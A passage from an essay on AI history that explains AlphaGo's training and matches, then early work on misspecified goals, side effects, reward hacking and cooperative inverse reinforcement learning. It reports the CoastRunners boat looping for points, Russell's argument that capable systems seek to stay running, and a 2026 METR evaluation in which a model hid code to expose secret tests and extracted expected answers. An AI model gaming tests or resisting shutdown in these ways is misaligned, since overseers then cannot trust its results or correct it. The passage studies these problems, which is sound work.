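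They gave two reasons why a good predictor might still play badly. Its own moves, or a weak opponent's, could lead to positions that don't arise between experts, a problem Pomerleau had met when training a network to drive. A predictor that finds the expert's move half the time but plays terribly otherwise will also lose. Earlier move predictors had played poorly, but these two networks won between 85% and 91% of their games against GNU Go, a traditional program, without looking ahead. Against Fuego, which used Monte Carlo tree search, they won 12% and 14%. The network trained on professional games had the lower prediction score but played at least as well as the other, so a prediction score depends partly on whose moves the network has to predict.

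*Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2014) used 29.4 million positions from KGS, an online Go server, and described a 12-layer network that predicted 55% of the players' moves. Aja Huang, one of the four researchers and a 6-dan amateur, predicted 52% on a random sample, with a margin of error of about six points. The network that predicted moves better also played better. A small three-layer network that predicted 37.5% of the moves won 3% of its games against the program GNU Go, while the 12-layer network won 97%.

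But the network played far below 6-dan level, so predicting as many expert moves as a 6-dan player is evidently much easier than playing as well as one. The network won only 11% of its games against Pachi, a search program of about 2-dan strength, when Pachi ran 100,000 rollouts per move.

The KGS games came from players of all strengths, with more games from the weaker ones. Maddison and colleagues kept the weaker players' games and gave the network the rank of the player behind each move as an input, which they could then set during play. Against a fixed opponent, the network won 49% of its games when set to 1 dan, 60% at 5 dan and 68% at 9 dan. An imitator can thus learn from weak players and still copy strong ones, though it can't be set above the highest rank in the data. When combined with a search of 100,000 rollouts per move, the network beat the version without search in 87% of games.

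### From matching moves to winning games

All four researchers went on to work on AlphaGo. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, describe a training process that again begins with imitation. They trained a 13-layer policy network on about 30 million positions from KGS games by players ranked 6 to 9 dan. Each update changes the weights $\sigma$ so as to raise the probability of the human player's move $a$ in position $s$:

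$$\Delta\sigma \propto \frac{\partial \log p_\sigma(a\mid s)}{\partial\sigma}.$$

This training is the same as AlexNet's, with moves in place of classes. The network that AlphaGo used in matches predicted 55.4% of the moves in games it had not seen. A larger version, which averaged its predictions over eight rotations and reflections of the board, predicted 57.0%. The larger version won 69% of games against the match network when both played without search. But it took more than ten times as long per position, and it won only 5% when both were used inside the search.

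In the second stage, a copy of this network with weights $\rho$ played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. The reward $z$ was 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with nothing before the end of the game. For every move $a_t$ that it had played in position $s_t$, the update was

$$\Delta\rho \propto \frac{\partial \log p_\rho(a_t\mid s_t)}{\partial\rho}\,z_t.$$

This is the imitation formula multiplied by the result, $z$. Imitation always makes the human move more probable, whereas this formula makes the program's own move more probable after a win and less probable after a loss. One game is a poor guide, because winners also make bad moves. But if the program plays a certain move in 1,000 games and wins 520 of them, with steps of equal size, the 480 downward steps cancel 480 of the upward ones, and the remaining 40 make the move more probable. In a second pass, Silver and colleagues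 subtracted the expected result from $z$, so that winning a game the program was already expected to win changed the probabilities little. This stage took 1.28 million games and one day on 50 graphics processors.

Tesauro had warned that in a game without dice, a program that played itself might keep returning to the same few positions. AlphaGo already played much like people when it began playing itself. It also faced changing opponents and chose its moves at random, according to the probabilities it gave them. All three helped to vary its games.

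The new policy won more than 80% of its games against the imitating policy it had started from. Without search, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi at 100,000 simulations per move. The article compares this with the 11% that the 2014 network had won, but that comparison overstates the effect of self-play, because much of the difference came from better imitation. In a separate tournament, AlphaGo's imitating policy, also without search, won 55% of its games against Pachi at 400,000 simulations per move.

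### Learning who is winning

The third stage trained a value network, which estimates the result to expect from a position if the self-play policy plays both sides. With weights $\theta$, the update moves the estimate $v_\theta(s)$ towards the actual result:

$$\Delta\theta \propto \frac{\partial v_\theta(s)}{\partial\theta}\,\big(z - v_\theta(s)\big).$$

TD-Gammon had learned a value function too, but it used the next estimate as a provisional target until the game ended.

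Silver and colleagues first tried to train the value network on the human games. Successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and all share the same result, so the network memorised games instead of learning to judge positions. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. They then generated more than 30 million games by computer and used a single position from each:

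1. The program picked a random number $U$ between 1 and 450.
2. The imitating policy played the first $U-1$ moves for both sides.
3. The program made one legal move completely at random.
4. The self-play policy finished the game. The position after the random move and the final result became one training example.

With this data the error was 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones, so memorisation had almost disappeared. No person had judged any of the positions, although most came from games that opened in a human style. A single estimate from the network was nearly as accurate as playing the position out many times with the self-play policy, and it used 1/15,000 of the computation.

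### One step of the search

AlphaGo's search builds a tree of possible continuations. For every move $a$ from a position $s$ in the tree, it stores three numbers: the probability $P$ that the imitating policy gives the move, the number of visits $N$ it has had so far, and the average result $Q$ of those visits. $Q$ runs from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, so 0.4 means a 70% chance of winning. Each simulation starts from the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest value of

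$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

The second term is a bonus for moves that a human expert would likely play and that the search has rarely tried. The constant $c$ was 5.

Suppose a position has only three legal moves and the search has visited it 100 times. The square root is then 10, and the bonus is $50P/(1+N)$:

| Move | $P$ | $N$ | $Q$ | Bonus | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
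| A | 0.70 | 70 | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| B | 0.29 | 29 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| C | 0.01 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.65 |

The simulation follows C. Experts would hardly ever play it, but its one visit so far went well.

When the simulation reaches the edge of the tree, at position $s_L$, AlphaGo evaluates that position in two ways. The value network gives an estimate, and a rollout plays the game to the end with result $z_L$. The rollout uses a much simpler policy that predicts only 24.2% of human moves but chooses one in two microseconds instead of three milliseconds. AlphaGo combines the two evaluations as

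$$V(s_L) = (1-\lambda)\,v_\theta(s_L) + \lambda z_L, \qquad \lambda = 0.5.$$

If the network estimates 0.2 for the player who chose C, and the rollout ends in a loss for that player, then $V = 0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times (-1) = -0.4$. C now has two visits with an average of 0, and its sum falls to about 0.17, so the next simulation through this position follows A.

When its time is up, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits, not the one with the highest average. A high average can come from one lucky simulation, as C's did, but a move gets many visits only if it keeps doing well.

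### Why the imitating policy kept its place

AlphaGo played worse when $P$ came from the self-play policy than when it came from the imitating policy, even though the self-play policy won four out of five games between the two. Silver and colleagues thought this was probably because people choose "a diverse beam of promising moves", while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one.

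The formula for the bonus makes this explanation plausible. After 100 visits, an untried move with $P = 0.05$ has a bonus of 2.5, and the search will try it at once. With $P = 0.001$ the bonus is 0.05, and the search will pass over the move for a long time. A search depends on the policy's second and third choices because its purpose is to find out when the first choice is wrong, while a player without look-ahead can ignore them. The article gives no figures for how much worse the self-play policy did in this role and no test of the explanation, so it remains a reasonable guess.

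The value network, however, worked better in AlphaGo when it was trained on games played by the self-play policy rather than the imitating one. In the finished program, the policy trained to imitate people suggested which moves to examine, and the value network trained on self-play games provided half of the evaluation of the resulting positions.

### Other programs and Fan Hui

AlphaGo, running on one machine with 48 processors and 8 graphics processors, won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. It also won 77% of the games in which it gave Crazy Stone, one of the strongest commercial programs, a four-stone head start.

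Silver and colleagues also removed parts of the program and rated each version on the Elo scale, on which a lead of 230 points corresponds to winning about 79% of games:

| Version | Rating |
|---|---|
| Full program, one machine | 2,890 |
| Without the value network | 2,416 |
| Without rollouts | 2,177 |
| Without the policy network | 2,077 |
| Crazy Stone | 1,929 |
| Imitating policy alone, no search | 1,517 |

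The version of AlphaGo without the value network used nothing from self-play, because both of its policies had learned from human moves. It was already almost 500 points ahead of Crazy Stone. The value network, which contributed everything AlphaGo had gained from playing itself, added nearly 500 more. So roughly half of AlphaGo's lead over earlier programs came from combining search with a better imitation of people, and half came from self-play.

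Self-play mattered a great deal against professionals. Fan Hui, the European champion and a 2-dan professional, had a rating of 2,908 on this scale. By the usual formula, the version without self-play would win about 6% of its games against him. This estimate is rough because the link between programs' ratings and people's is based on ten games.

AlphaGo played those ten games against Fan Hui from 5 to 9 October 2015, running on 1,202 processors and 176 graphics processors. It won all five formal games, in which each player had an hour of thinking time. No program had beaten a professional on the full board without a handicap before, and many people had expected this to take at least another decade. AlphaGo won the five informal games 3–2, with only three 30-second periods of thinking time per player. Both sides had agreed beforehand that only the formal games would decide the match, but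 the two informal losses still belong in an estimate of AlphaGo's strength. The article's claim that AlphaGo played "at the level of the strongest human players" went beyond the evidence, since Fan Hui was not one of them.

AlphaGo beat expert players with a fairly selective search. It evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue judged positions using a formula that its programmers wrote by hand.

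### The match against Lee Sedol

Lee Sedol was a 9-dan professional and, in DeepMind's words, the top player of the past decade. Before the match he predicted that he would win in a "landslide", according to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*. Professionals who had studied AlphaGo's games against Fan Hui also expected him to win, and gave AlphaGo a 5% to 10% chance of winning each game, according to an article from the University of Toronto. Even with a 10% chance per game, AlphaGo would win at least four games out of five in fewer than one in 2,000 matches. But the professionals were judging the program as it had played in October, and DeepMind had five months to improve it before the match.

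The match took place in Seoul from 9 to 15 March 2016, for a prize of one million dollars. Each player had two hours per game, followed by three overtime periods of 60 seconds. In *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge*, Hassabis (2016) describes every game. Demis Hassabis headed DeepMind, but he also quotes professionals who had no stake in the program.

AlphaGo won the first game after a long series of fights in which Lee played very aggressively. Lee played more safely in the second and lost again. American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016) reports that he told reporters "I am speechless" and said he had not felt ahead at any point. In the third game, he tried to complicate a bad position with an all-or-nothing fight and resigned after 176 moves. AlphaGo had now won the match, but they still played the remaining two games. Lee won the fourth and lost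 the fifth, a close game of 280 moves.

Five games is a small sample. If two players are equally strong, a given player will win at least four out of five games about 19% of the time. The score alone is therefore good evidence against the professionals' forecast but weak evidence that AlphaGo was the better player. The moves provide further evidence, especially those in the second and fourth games.

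### Move 37

On the 37th move of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above one of Lee's stones on the fourth. This move, called a shoulder hit, presses the opponent towards the edge, building influence over the centre but conceding territory. Players generally thought that a shoulder hit on the fifth line conceded too much.

Google put the chance that a person would play this move at 1 in 10,000. The figure is an estimate by a network trained on people's moves, not a count of human games. The chance of picking the move at random from the board's roughly 325 empty points was about 30 times higher. Hundreds of pointless moves in any position have a probability this low, so the figure is remarkable only if the move was good.

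First reactions were mixed. A player following the game in the forum thread *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind* had read that a move by AlphaGo made the Chinese champion Gu Li and other professionals laugh, and wondered if it was this one. This secondhand account may refer to another move. Robert Jasiek replied that Masaki Takemiya, a professional famous for playing towards the centre, had made comparable high moves and would approve. According to Hassabis, Michael Redmond, the 9-dan professional who commented on the match in English, praised the "great beauty" of AlphaGo's opening.

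The rest of the game supported the move. In *AlphaGo Don't Care*, written the same day, the Go programmer Anders Kierulf (2016) noted that AlphaGo had exchanged moves in that area at move 15, when professionals would have waited. He wrote that the shoulder hit made sense of those earlier stones and that AlphaGo ended up with ten points of territory there. According to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo, a stronger program by other developers, would have exchanged one pair of moves first and then played the same move. KataGo learned by methods similar to AlphaGo's, so its analysis isn't fully independent, but it is much better evidence than the win alone, since a player can win in spite of a bad move. Lee later said that he had thought of AlphaGo as merely a machine that calculates probabilities, but that the move had changed his mind. Google DeepMind quotes him as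 saying, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

The policy trained to imitate people could delay AlphaGo's search from trying a move that people almost never play, but could not prevent it. Under the published rule, an untried move with $P = 0.0001$ gets a bonus of $0.0005\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of visits to the position. Suppose the search treats an untried move as even, with $Q = 0$, and the current favourite has an average of 0.1 and almost no bonus left. The unlikely move then gets its first visit after about 40,000 simulations, which would take seconds on AlphaGo's hardware, since its rollouts ran at up to 1,000 per second on each processor thread. After that first visit, whether the search returns to the move depends on how well it does. AlphaGo plays the most visited move, so the search must have kept returning to this one.

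### Move 78

In the fourth game, AlphaGo held a strong position until Lee wedged a stone between two of its stones in the middle of the board. Google estimated the same 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play this move, the 78th. AlphaGo replied with a mistake. Hassabis wrote during the game that AlphaGo had "thought" it was doing well, then explained that he meant only the output of the value network. WGBH's *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016) reports that the network's estimate of AlphaGo's chance of winning was about 70% at move 79 and did not fall sharply until move 87. AlphaGo resigned after 180 moves.

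Gu Li called Lee's wedge a divine move. But Redmond went over the game again the next day and became convinced that it "didn't actually work" (Garlock, *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*, 2016). Two other professional commentators could not make it work against correct answers either, according to a post in the forum thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* (2016). KataGo's later analysis supports this, since KataGo would have kept a comfortable lead for AlphaGo's side, according to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020). The 70% at move 79 may therefore have been about right for a player who knew the correct reply. AlphaGo's failure was that it replied incorrectly and its value network took eight moves to reflect the damage.

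Part of the reason is probably that AlphaGo uses the same policy network to predict its opponent's moves as to suggest its own. It runs very few simulations of a reply with a probability of 0.0001, so it would hardly have prepared for the wedge. This can't be the whole explanation, because AlphaGo had time to search from the new position after the wedge was played. According to Wikipedia's article on AlphaGo, Huang said in a June 2016 lecture that the policy network had not guided the search to the right continuation, and that the team had since fixed the weakness. In the fifth game, Redmond saw a similar mistake at move 48, again in the middle of the board, but AlphaGo recovered and won.

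Lee was behind, so it was sensible to look for a move the program was not prepared for, even if a perfect opponent could have answered it. The move he found also exposed a weakness that 494 wins in 495 games against other programs had not revealed.

### How far AlphaGo went beyond its teachers

AlphaGo beat much stronger players than those it had copied. It learned from games by people ranked 6 to 9 dan on an internet server, most of whom would have had no chance against Lee. Averaging out those players' mistakes, as the Lichess chess networks later did, accounts for little of AlphaGo's strength. The policy that imitated them already had that benefit, yet on its own it was rated nearly 1,400 points below Fan Hui. The rest of AlphaGo's strength came from calculating ahead and from the results of games that no person had played.

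Move 37 is weaker evidence than the match results, despite its fame. It is one move among several hundred, and people picked it out afterwards because it looked strange. Jasiek's comparison with Takemiya also suggests that the idea behind it had some precedent in human play. Professionals began to reconsider moves they had long avoided, which is more telling than Move 37. The Korean professional Song Taegon remarked on this change after the fourth game. Backgammon players had similarly revised their openings after TD-Gammon. In September 2016 DeepMind published detailed commentaries by Fan Hui, Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang on the games, with AlphaGo's assessments of the positions, so that other players could study them.

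The match could not show whether AlphaGo needed human games. Human moves were the basis for the starting point of self-play, the rollout policy, the probabilities that guided the search, and the openings of the games used to train the value network. Finding out required training a different program without any human games, which DeepMind did in 2017 with AlphaGo Zero.

Google concluded that technology like AlphaGo's could help other fields by finding solutions that people are trained not to see or would not consider. It also wrote that a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities was still a long way off. Like backgammon, Go offers unlimited simulated practice and a clear winner, which most other fields lack.

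## 2014 to 2016: the problem of stating the right goal

AlphaGo's reward was 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and the rules of Go make it clear who has won. A program that maximises this reward does what its designers want, even if its moves look strange. Few other goals are so easy to write down. The designer of an office-cleaning robot can reward it for clean floors, but also wants it to avoid damaging the furniture and to leave people's papers alone, and probably won't think of every such requirement.

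A robot that copies a human cleaner takes over many of these limits without anyone stating them. Suppose the cleaner has 60 minutes, cleans one square metre per minute, and spends ten of the minutes going carefully around fragile things. The copy spends ten minutes on care too, although nobody told it why. Now suppose a second robot gets one point per square metre. It chooses $c$ minutes of cleaning and $d$ minutes of care to

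$$\text{maximise } c \quad \text{subject to} \quad c + d = 60.$$

The answer is $c = 60$ and $d = 0$. The reward contains nothing against care, but care takes time that could earn points.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, put this in general terms in November 2014. AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell’s description of AI risk* quotes him as saying that when a system optimises a function of $n$ variables and the objective depends on only $k$ of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". Russell compared this to the story of King Midas, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want." This does not always happen, because it depends on a trade-off. The robot rewarded for clean floor would go around the vase if the broken shards would slow it down more than the detour.

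### From *Superintelligence* to the open letter

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which is about machines far more capable than people at almost everything. He argued that high intelligence can serve almost any goal, so a machine would not come to share human values just by becoming more intelligent. In one of his examples, the goal is to make people smile. A weak machine might have to tell jokes, but a powerful enough one could paralyse people's faces into a permanent grin. Greater ability therefore makes a badly stated goal more dangerous, because the machine has more ways to meet the goal as written.

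Russell added that any sufficiently capable system would try to keep itself running and acquire resources, because both help with almost any task. A system with a wrong goal would do this only if it could also plan and act in the wider world. AlphaGo can only choose points on a Go board, so it has no way to keep itself switched on.

Russell was responding to *The Myth Of AI*, a talk by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier on the website Edge. Lanier (2014) called the fear of machines taking over a kind of religious thinking, and pointed out that automatic translation only works because millions of human translators supply fresh examples every day, usually without being asked or paid. Russell answered that the main concern was machines' ability to make high-quality decisions, and that consciousness had nothing to do with it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks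 of advanced AI, complained in *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”* (2014) that some participants had probably not had time to read Bostrom's book. Lanier was right about translation systems, which imitate people, but his point is less reassuring about a system that learns from a score and doesn't need human examples.

Russell wanted the field to aim for machines whose objectives provably match human values, and he called this the problem of *value alignment*. In early January 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run organisation concerned with risks to humanity, held a conference on the future of AI in Puerto Rico. An open letter followed on 11 January, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, reports that Elon Musk announced four days later that he would give $10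 million for the kind of research the letter called for.

The Future of Life Institute's letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), says only one thing about goals, that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." Its signatories included Russell, Bostrom and Musk, as well as people who had built the systems of the period, such as Geoffrey Hinton, Ilya Sutskever and DeepMind's three founders. So many people could sign because the letter only recommended research and did not claim that superhuman machines were near or likely to be disastrous. The signatures are evidence that leading researchers thought the question worth studying, but little evidence that they accepted Bostrom's answer.

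### Side effects

In June 2016, six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley restated the problem for ordinary machine learning. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, thought that extreme scenarios led to "unnecessarily speculative discussions". They wrote about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that nobody intended, and took most of their examples from an imaginary cleaning robot. Two of their five problems come from a wrong reward: side effects and reward hacking. Two others concern learning itself, since a robot may try out a wet mop on an electrical socket, or take habits from an office to a factory where they are dangerous. (The fifth, scalable oversight, is about rewards that are too expensive to check often.)

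A side effect is damage to something the reward leaves out, such as a vase in the robot's path. The designer can subtract points for breaking vases, but can't list everything else a robot might break. Amodei and colleagues therefore considered a general penalty for changing the world. The simplest version subtracts the distance $d(s_t, s_0)$ between the present state $s_t$ and the starting state $s_0$. But the robot then also loses points when people change things, which gives it a reason to stop them.

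A better version compares the present state with the state that would exist if the robot had done nothing. But it is not always clear what doing nothing means, since a robot that stops all its motors while carrying a heavy box will drop it. The distance between the two states also depends on how the designer describes the world. For example, a spinning fan can be described as staying the same or as constantly changing.

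Another idea was to penalise the robot's power to affect things, whether or not it uses that power. A measure called *empowerment* is the largest amount of information that an agent's choice of actions can carry about what happens next. A button that cuts the electricity to a million houses has two settings, pressed or not, so it counts as

$$\log_2 2 = 1 \text{ bit},$$

the same as the switch on a desk lamp. Penalising empowerment could even lead a robot to smash a vase now, to get rid of the option of smashing it later. Amodei and colleagues presented all of these as preliminary ideas, and none of them amounts to a solution.

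### Reward hacking

In reward hacking, the agent gets a high reward in a way its designers did not intend. If they reward a cleaning robot for seeing no mess, it can close its eyes. If they reward it for each mess it cleans up, it can make more messes. Or they might notice that a robot that cleans well uses a lot of bleach, and reward it for using bleach. The robot can then pour the bleach down the drain. This is a case of *Goodhart's law*, by which a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target. Before training, bleach use went along with clean floors, but optimising for bleach use broke that connection.

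An agent that can affect its surroundings might also interfere with its reward, since a sensor or software has to compute it. Amodei and colleagues were especially worried about cases where a person supplies the reward, because the agent could increase its reward by coercing or harming that person.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" discusses several defences against reward hacking and identifies a weakness in most of them. Capping the reward removes the attraction of rare, enormous payoffs, but a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess can still reach the cap by closing its eyes. Several different measures are harder to fool than one, unless the same trick works on all of them. Designers could plant a loophole and monitor whether the agent exploits it, but a capable agent might recognise the trap and avoid it.

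Almost all of this was thought experiment, but there were a few real cases. In one, an evolutionary algorithm meant to design a circuit that kept time instead produced a radio that picked up signals from a nearby computer. Amodei and colleagues argued that such cases had common causes beyond careless design. They also predicted, with little data in 2016 to support it, that reward hacking would become more common as agents and their environments grew more complex.

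### The boat that never finished

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (December 2016) gives a clear, accidental example with a modern reinforcement learner. It describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress. OpenAI used those points as the reward, assuming that a high score would mean a good race.

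The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but it scored on average 20% higher than human players, and higher than anyone could by completing the course normally.

Suppose a boat that races properly hits 15 targets and finishes the race in one minute. A boat that circles instead, hitting three targets every ten seconds, hits 18 in the same minute, which is 20% more, and can keep circling after that.

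OpenAI gave the difference only as a percentage and did not say who the players were or how long they had practised. That matters less here than it did for Atari, because anyone who watches the boat can see that it isn't racing, so the agent's superhuman score was the wrong measure of its performance.

DeepMind (2020) later described the targets as a *shaping reward*, a reward that an agent gets on the way to a goal to make learning easier. Such rewards can change which policy is best, but there is a form that doesn't. Give every position $s$ a value $\Phi(s)$, for instance the distance covered along the track, and pay the agent the change in that value at each step. Leaving out discounting, a trip through positions $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$ then earns

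$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0),$$

which is zero for any circle. This would have stopped the boat from profiting by its loop. It works because progress in a race is easy to define, and it would be much harder to write down $\Phi$ for a well-run office.

OpenAI suggested going back to people. An agent that imitates human players would finish the race because they do, and a few human judgements of the agent's runs might also have been enough to stop the circling. (Learning a reward from human judgements later became a standard method.)

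### A machine that is unsure of its reward

Every remedy so far still gives the machine a number to maximise as if it were correct. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and a colleague, all at Berkeley, proposed in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) that the machine should treat the reward as something it doesn't yet know.

Ordinary *inverse reinforcement learning* infers which reward would explain a person's observed behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two flaws in using it directly. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning could end up wanting coffee itself, when it should learn to bring that person coffee. Second, the method assumes that people act as if they were alone, but someone who wants to teach a robot will do things that are inefficient in themselves, such as pointing out where the spare coffee is.

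They therefore defined a game for two players, a human and a robot:

1. The world is in a state $s$. The human takes an action $a^H$ and the robot an action $a^R$, and together these determine the probabilities of the next state.
2. A parameter $\theta$ describes what the human wants. The human knows $\theta$, and the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value.
3. Both players see each other's actions and both receive the same reward, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$.
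4. The best pair of policies is the one with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards.

The robot gains only if the human does, and it learns about $\theta$ from the human's actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the robot can play optimally by tracking only the current state and the probabilities it assigns to values of $\theta$. This makes the game exponentially easier to solve than a general cooperative game with hidden information, although it can still be very hard.

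In their example, which can be worked out by hand, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the human and a staple is worth $1-\theta$. The robot considers all values of $\theta$ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The human goes first and makes two items in any combination. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

Suppose the human simply makes whichever item is worth more, and makes two staples. The robot can conclude that $\theta$ is below 0.5. The average of the remaining values is 0.25, so the robot makes 90 staples, which have an expected value of $90 \times 0.75 = 67.5$, compared with 50 for the mixture and 22.5 for 90 paperclips.

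But if $\theta = 0.49$, the human barely prefers staples, and the 90 staples are worth only $90 \times 0.51 = 45.9$. A human who understands how the robot reasons will make one of each instead. This lowers the value of the human's own two items by 0.02, but the robot responds with 50 of each, worth 50. In general, two staples followed by the robot's 90 are worth $92(1-\theta)$, while one of each followed by the robot's 50 of each is worth 51. The human should therefore make one of each whenever $\theta$ lies between $41/92 \approx 0.446$ and $51/92 \approx 0.554$.

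Averaged over all values of $\theta$, the robot's output is worth this much to the human:

| Robot | Average value |
|---|---|
| Certain that only staples count | 45.0 |
| Unsure of $\theta$, sees nothing | 50.0 |
| Unsure, watches a human who makes the more valuable item | 67.5 |
| Unsure, watches a human who also teaches | 67.8 |

The robot that is certain what the person wants makes 90 staples even for someone who wants only paperclips, and it does the same after seeing that person make two paperclips. Nearly all of the improvement in this example comes from the robot being unsure what the person wants and watching what they do, and very little comes from teaching.

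Teaching mattered more in their simulations of a robot on a grid, where some squares were worth more than others. Across 500 random rewards in each condition, the robot learned the reward more accurately from demonstrations designed to teach than from demonstrations that only collected as much reward as possible. However, the "human" was a program that calculated what to demonstrate, so the simulations did not test how well real people would teach. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that nobody can program a person to follow the optimal policy.

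Uncertainty also affects whether people can stop a machine. If someone reaches for the off switch, a robot that is unsure of $\theta$ can take this as evidence that it is doing something wrong, while a robot that is certain of its reward learns nothing from it. Amodei and colleagues mentioned this use of the idea, but thought practical systems that could avoid side effects in this way were still far off.

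However, the robot can only be unsure about what its designers let vary. In the example, $\theta$ sets the value of paperclips relative to staples, but not the value of the wire used to make them. If the human would rather save wire, no value of $\theta$ represents that preference, and the robot will make at least 90 items whatever the human does. The designer no longer has to know the right reward, but still has to describe a set of possible rewards that includes it.

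### Ng, Etzioni and the replies

Andrew Ng, the chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, was the best-known sceptic. In Splinter's February 2015 interview, *The case against killer robots*, he compared trying to prevent evil AI to trying to prevent overpopulation on Mars, a problem that might arise in hundreds of years but that nobody can usefully work on now. He saw no path from the software of the day to software that would "turn evil", and thought human-level AI would need very different algorithms. Translation programs had been trained on far more text than any person could read in a lifetime and still translated worse than people did. He repeated the Mars comparison on 9 March 2016, the day of AlphaGo's first game against Lee Sedol. Fortune (2016) reports that he didn't object to committees on the subject but didn't want to sit on one.

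Part of Ng's case, in *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, was that almost all the economic and social value of deep learning still came through supervised learning. That was a good reason to think a wrong reward could do little harm in 2016, since few systems in use had been trained on a reward, but it was a weaker reason to postpone the research. The boat had gone wrong without new algorithms or evil intent, and Amodei and colleagues had just listed experiments that researchers could run on existing systems.

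In the autumn of 2016, Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, used a survey to argue that few experts considered AI a threat to humanity. He had asked them when machines would reach superintelligence. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that 80 people answered, 41% of those he asked. Nobody expected superintelligence within ten years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% said never. Etzioni called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon".

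Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that the survey had asked about dates, not threats. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years", and he and Dafoe asked whether people should also ignore climate change if its worst effects were that far away. Bostrom had cited another survey, of the most cited AI researchers, that did ask about outcomes. More than half of the respondents gave at least a 15% chance that human-level machines would turn out badly for humanity. Bostrom also states in his book that his argument doesn't depend on a breakthrough being near.

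They were right about what the survey could show. Etzioni's reply apologised for having quoted an insult to Bostrom and otherwise left the details to be settled later. His position was closer to theirs than the exchange suggests. He had signed the open letter, and he told Inverse that it was reasonable to think about malevolent AI on a scale of 50 or 100 years. The remaining disagreement was mostly about urgency. Neither sceptic offered a way to write down a complete goal, or an argument that a powerful optimiser would be safe without one.

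### Cheating on a test in 2026

Ten years later, reward hacking was common enough to spoil measurements. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its *50% time horizon*, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counts exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden method as cheating. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it hid code that revealed the secret tests in its intermediate submissions, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

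The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | over 270 hours | beyond the test's reliable range |

METR did not consider any of the three measurements robust. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, for the same model and the same runs. Excluding the runs that involved cheating doesn't solve the problem, because it removes all the data for several of the longest tasks.

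This fits the 2016 prediction that hacking would become more common as agents and their environments became more complex. But it is one comparison among models, and METR believes that prompts and task wording also affect how often a model cheats. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so easy to see, and that OpenAI's monitoring had picked up similar incidents inside the company. METR would worry more if later models showed much less misbehaviour, since they might only have learned to hide it better.

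In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined how OpenAI's agents came to hack the company Hugging Face during a test. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, they judged that learning to trick the scoring program seemed a more important motive than finding legitimate solutions.

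## 2014 to 2016: is copying people safer, and who can judge work better than their own?

A robot that copies a careful cleaner needs no reward for leaving a vase alone, because the cleaner leaves it alone. Between 2014 and 2016, a few researchers asked whether copying people could also keep much more capable systems safe, and looked for alternatives where it couldn't. Most of the alternatives needed someone to judge the system's work, and the judge might know less about that work than the system did.

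### The copycat

Christiano considers the simplest version in *Against mimicry*, an essay on the website Arbital. A "copycat" predicts what its user would do in its situation and does that. Its appeal is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do", so it won't plot to take over the world unless its user would.

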